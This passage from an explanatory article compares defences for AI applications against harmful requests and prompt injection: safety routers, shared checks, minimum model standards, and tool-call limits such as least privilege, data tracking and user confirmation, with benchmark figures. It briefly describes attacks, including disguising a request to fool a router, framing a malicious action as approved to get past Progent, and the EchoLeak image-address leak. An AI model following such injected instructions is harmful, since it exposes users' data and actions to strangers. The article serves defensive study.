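Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 38,869 requests, about half of them about security. They ran every request on 12 open models with 12 budgets each, which produced almost six million answers. Another 2,753 requests came from sources that the routers had not seen in training. The results use the scale described earlier, where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100. Among existing routers, R2-Router was the best overall on familiar sources and RADAR was the best overall on unfamiliar ones.

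| Router | Usefulness, familiar | Security, familiar | Usefulness, unfamiliar | Security, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter, large version | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| SCRouter, medium version | 52.9 | 70.9 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |

SCRouter greatly improves security without reducing usefulness. However, only about 37% of the benchmark's security requests involve harmful requests, cyberattacks, jailbreaks or prompt injection. The rest cover topics such as privacy, stereotypes and moral judgement, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a router handles attacks well.

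SCRouter's weak point is its classifier, which recognised 99.6% of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% from unfamiliar ones. SCRouter therefore treats about a quarter of security requests from unfamiliar sources much like ordinary questions, even when nobody is trying to fool it.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test attacks on the router itself. Their benchmark includes jailbreaks and injections, but people wrote those to fool language models, not SCRouter's classifier. An attacker would try to lower w. In the example above, SCRouter sends the request to the lax model once w falls below 0.32, and words that make the request look like a maths problem might lower it that far. The operator could stop w from falling below 0.4, but then the strict model would also answer ordinary questions, with a usefulness of 0.50 instead of 0.80. Zhang and colleagues describe SCRouter as "not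 a safety guarantee".

It is also unclear how much a safety router improves on using one safe model. Bhatti and Vaddina trained routers on some categories of harmful request and tested them on others. With three or more models to choose from, their tuned router always settled on a single model for the new categories. For familiar categories, it varied its choice of model and produced less harm on average than the best single model chosen with hindsight. Such a router may therefore help against known types of attack but add little against new ones. SCRouter's scale compares it with random and perfect choice, so it doesn't show whether SCRouter would beat one well-chosen model.

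A router can do even less about an indirect injection that arrives after it has chosen the model. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that a perfect router would lower the attack success rate on the agent benchmark AgentDojo by at most two percentage points. One model in that data was already almost perfectly safe, so the gain might be larger with other pools of models.

### Raising the floor

An operator can make safety depend less on which model answers. The operator can run the same safety check before or after every model, so that even a request sent to the least strict model has to pass it. The operator can also set a minimum standard and remove any model that fails it.

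Here is an invented pool of three models:

| Model | Cost per answer | Share of requests | Complies with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 cent | 60% | 40% |
| Medium | 3 cents | 25% | 8% |
| Large | 10 cents | 15% | 4% |

Suppose the router splits harmful requests among the models in the same proportions as ordinary ones, and removing the small model sends all its requests to the medium one. Suppose also a shared check costs 0.2 cents per request and stops 80% of the harmful requests that a model would have answered.

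| Choice | Cost of 1,000 requests | Attack success, no trigger | Attack success, all sent to the least strict model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three models | $28.50 | 26.6% | 40% |
| Remove the small model | $40.50 | 7.4% | 8% |
| Keep all three and add the check | $30.50 | 5.3% | 8% |

Removing the small model raises the cost by 42%, but harmful requests succeed much less often. A trigger then adds only 0.6 percentage points to the attacker's success rate, down from 13.4.

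The shared check gives similar protection for much less money, but the example makes it look better than it would be in practice. A real check would block some legitimate requests, and it might miss the same cleverly worded requests that get past the small model. An attacker who finds a way past the check can use the same method whichever model answers. If the check fails completely, the small model again complies with 40% of harmful requests, which can't happen if the operator has removed that model.

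Safety checks can also use routing to save money. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes SafeRoute, which uses a small safety model for most inputs and a larger one only for hard cases. This is sensible, but it adds another router, which an attacker could try to fool by making a harmful request look like an easy case.

A shared check can work very well against known prompt injections. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 54.53% of the time without a defence and 0.00% with its check, which used GPT-4.1. Such results call for caution because the benchmark's attacks predate the defence. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe how other researchers attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success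 rates close to zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

A minimum standard that considers only harmful requests will favour models that also refuse many harmless ones. The safest of the 44 models that Bhatti and Vaddina studied refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. The standard should also limit unnecessary refusals.

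A model may also meet the standard on the categories an operator tests and fail on others. Bhatti and Vaddina used some categories of request to choose the safest of the 44 models, and that model gave harmful answers to about 11% of requests in the remaining categories. The best model for each remaining category, chosen with hindsight, gave none. This measure is strict because it counts an answer as harmful if either of two judges does. With one judge alone, the gap between the chosen model and the best ones was only about one percentage point.

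The standard should apply to each model, including fallback models, together with its defences. In the AgentDojo data that Bhatti and Vaddina analysed, the strongest defence cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 6.8%. A model that fails without a defence may therefore pass with one.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Some defences assume that the model will eventually follow a malicious instruction and limit what happens next. A separate program can compare every tool call with a set of rules and block the call if it breaks them, whichever model made it. There are three common kinds of limit:

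- **Least privilege** gives an application only the permissions that its task needs. An assistant that answers questions about hotel rooms has no reason to send email.
- **Separating untrusted text from private data** means tracking where information came from and restricting where it can go. If a stranger's email has influenced a tool call, for example, the application can stop that call from sending out a private file.
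- **Confirmation** requires the user to approve consequential actions, such as making a payment.

Defenses that rely on the model to detect an attack are much less dependable. Bhatti and Vaddina examined logs of agents that had loaded files containing injected instructions. When an agent mentioned the injected text, harm followed in 0.4% of episodes, compared with 63% when it did not. But an attacker who knew that the model was GPT-5.4 could choose wording that reduced its detection rate from 22.6% to 3.0%. Four sets of rules that restricted the agents' actions allowed no successful attacks on one shared group of test episodes.

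Progent enforces least privilege by having a language model write rules for each task and ordinary code apply them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three sets of AgentDojo tasks and averaged three runs. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a routine, approved step, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it.

| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
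|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The last two columns give the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed while under attack. Progent stopped most attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks in every area except banking. It completed only half as many email and calendar tasks as it did without Progent, although no attack on those tasks had worked even then. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger model might write better rules and let the agent complete more tasks.

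The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. It was a single handwritten design, so the result is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this approach, and their results have not been peer reviewed.

Their summary of other evaluations suggests that the loss of usefulness can be much smaller. Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL, which tracks the source of each piece of data and who may read it, solved 77% of tasks with the model o3, compared with 84% without the defence. No injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded, but it used almost three times as many tokens. For RTBAS, which also tracks data, the reported loss of usefulness was about 2%. These are the developers'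 own figures. According to Narisetty and colleagues, researchers who later tried Progent and CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, found that the defences had trouble setting the right rules and blocked too much.

Progent has the closest thing to a comparison across models. Its developers reported success rates between 0.5% and 4.2% for their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o, and Narisetty and colleagues measured 2.6% for their own attacks on a much weaker model. These results fit the claim that such limits keep working when the underlying model changes, but the attacks were different and the comparison covers only two models. Usefulness probably depends more on the model, since a weaker one may write poor rules or fail to find another way to finish a task after the rules block its first attempt.

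Rules about tool calls also leave gaps. A hotel brochure can make an assistant praise the swimming pool without a tool call, so these rules can't block it. In EchoLeak, the data left through the address of an image in Copilot's answer, so a program that checked only tool calls would have missed it. Tracking the source of data fails if the user pastes in a stranger's text, because the system then treats that text as the user's own. CaMeL's developers also showed that their system could leak information indirectly, for example through the errors it produced.

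The hardest tasks require the assistant to act on untrusted text. If a user says, "Read this email and add any meeting to my calendar," the assistant has to act on what a stranger wrote. CaMeL and RTBAS ask the user to approve such actions. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people will get tired of approving requests, though they don't measure this. The programmers in the earlier gateway study had often turned approval off. Users would probably be more willing to read each request if they were asked only about actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo.

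The application should show the user the action itself, such as "Book the Pool Palace, two nights", rather than the model's description of it. A dishonest gateway can change both the action and the description, and unless the operator uses an attested gateway, the user's approval may be the last chance to notice the change.
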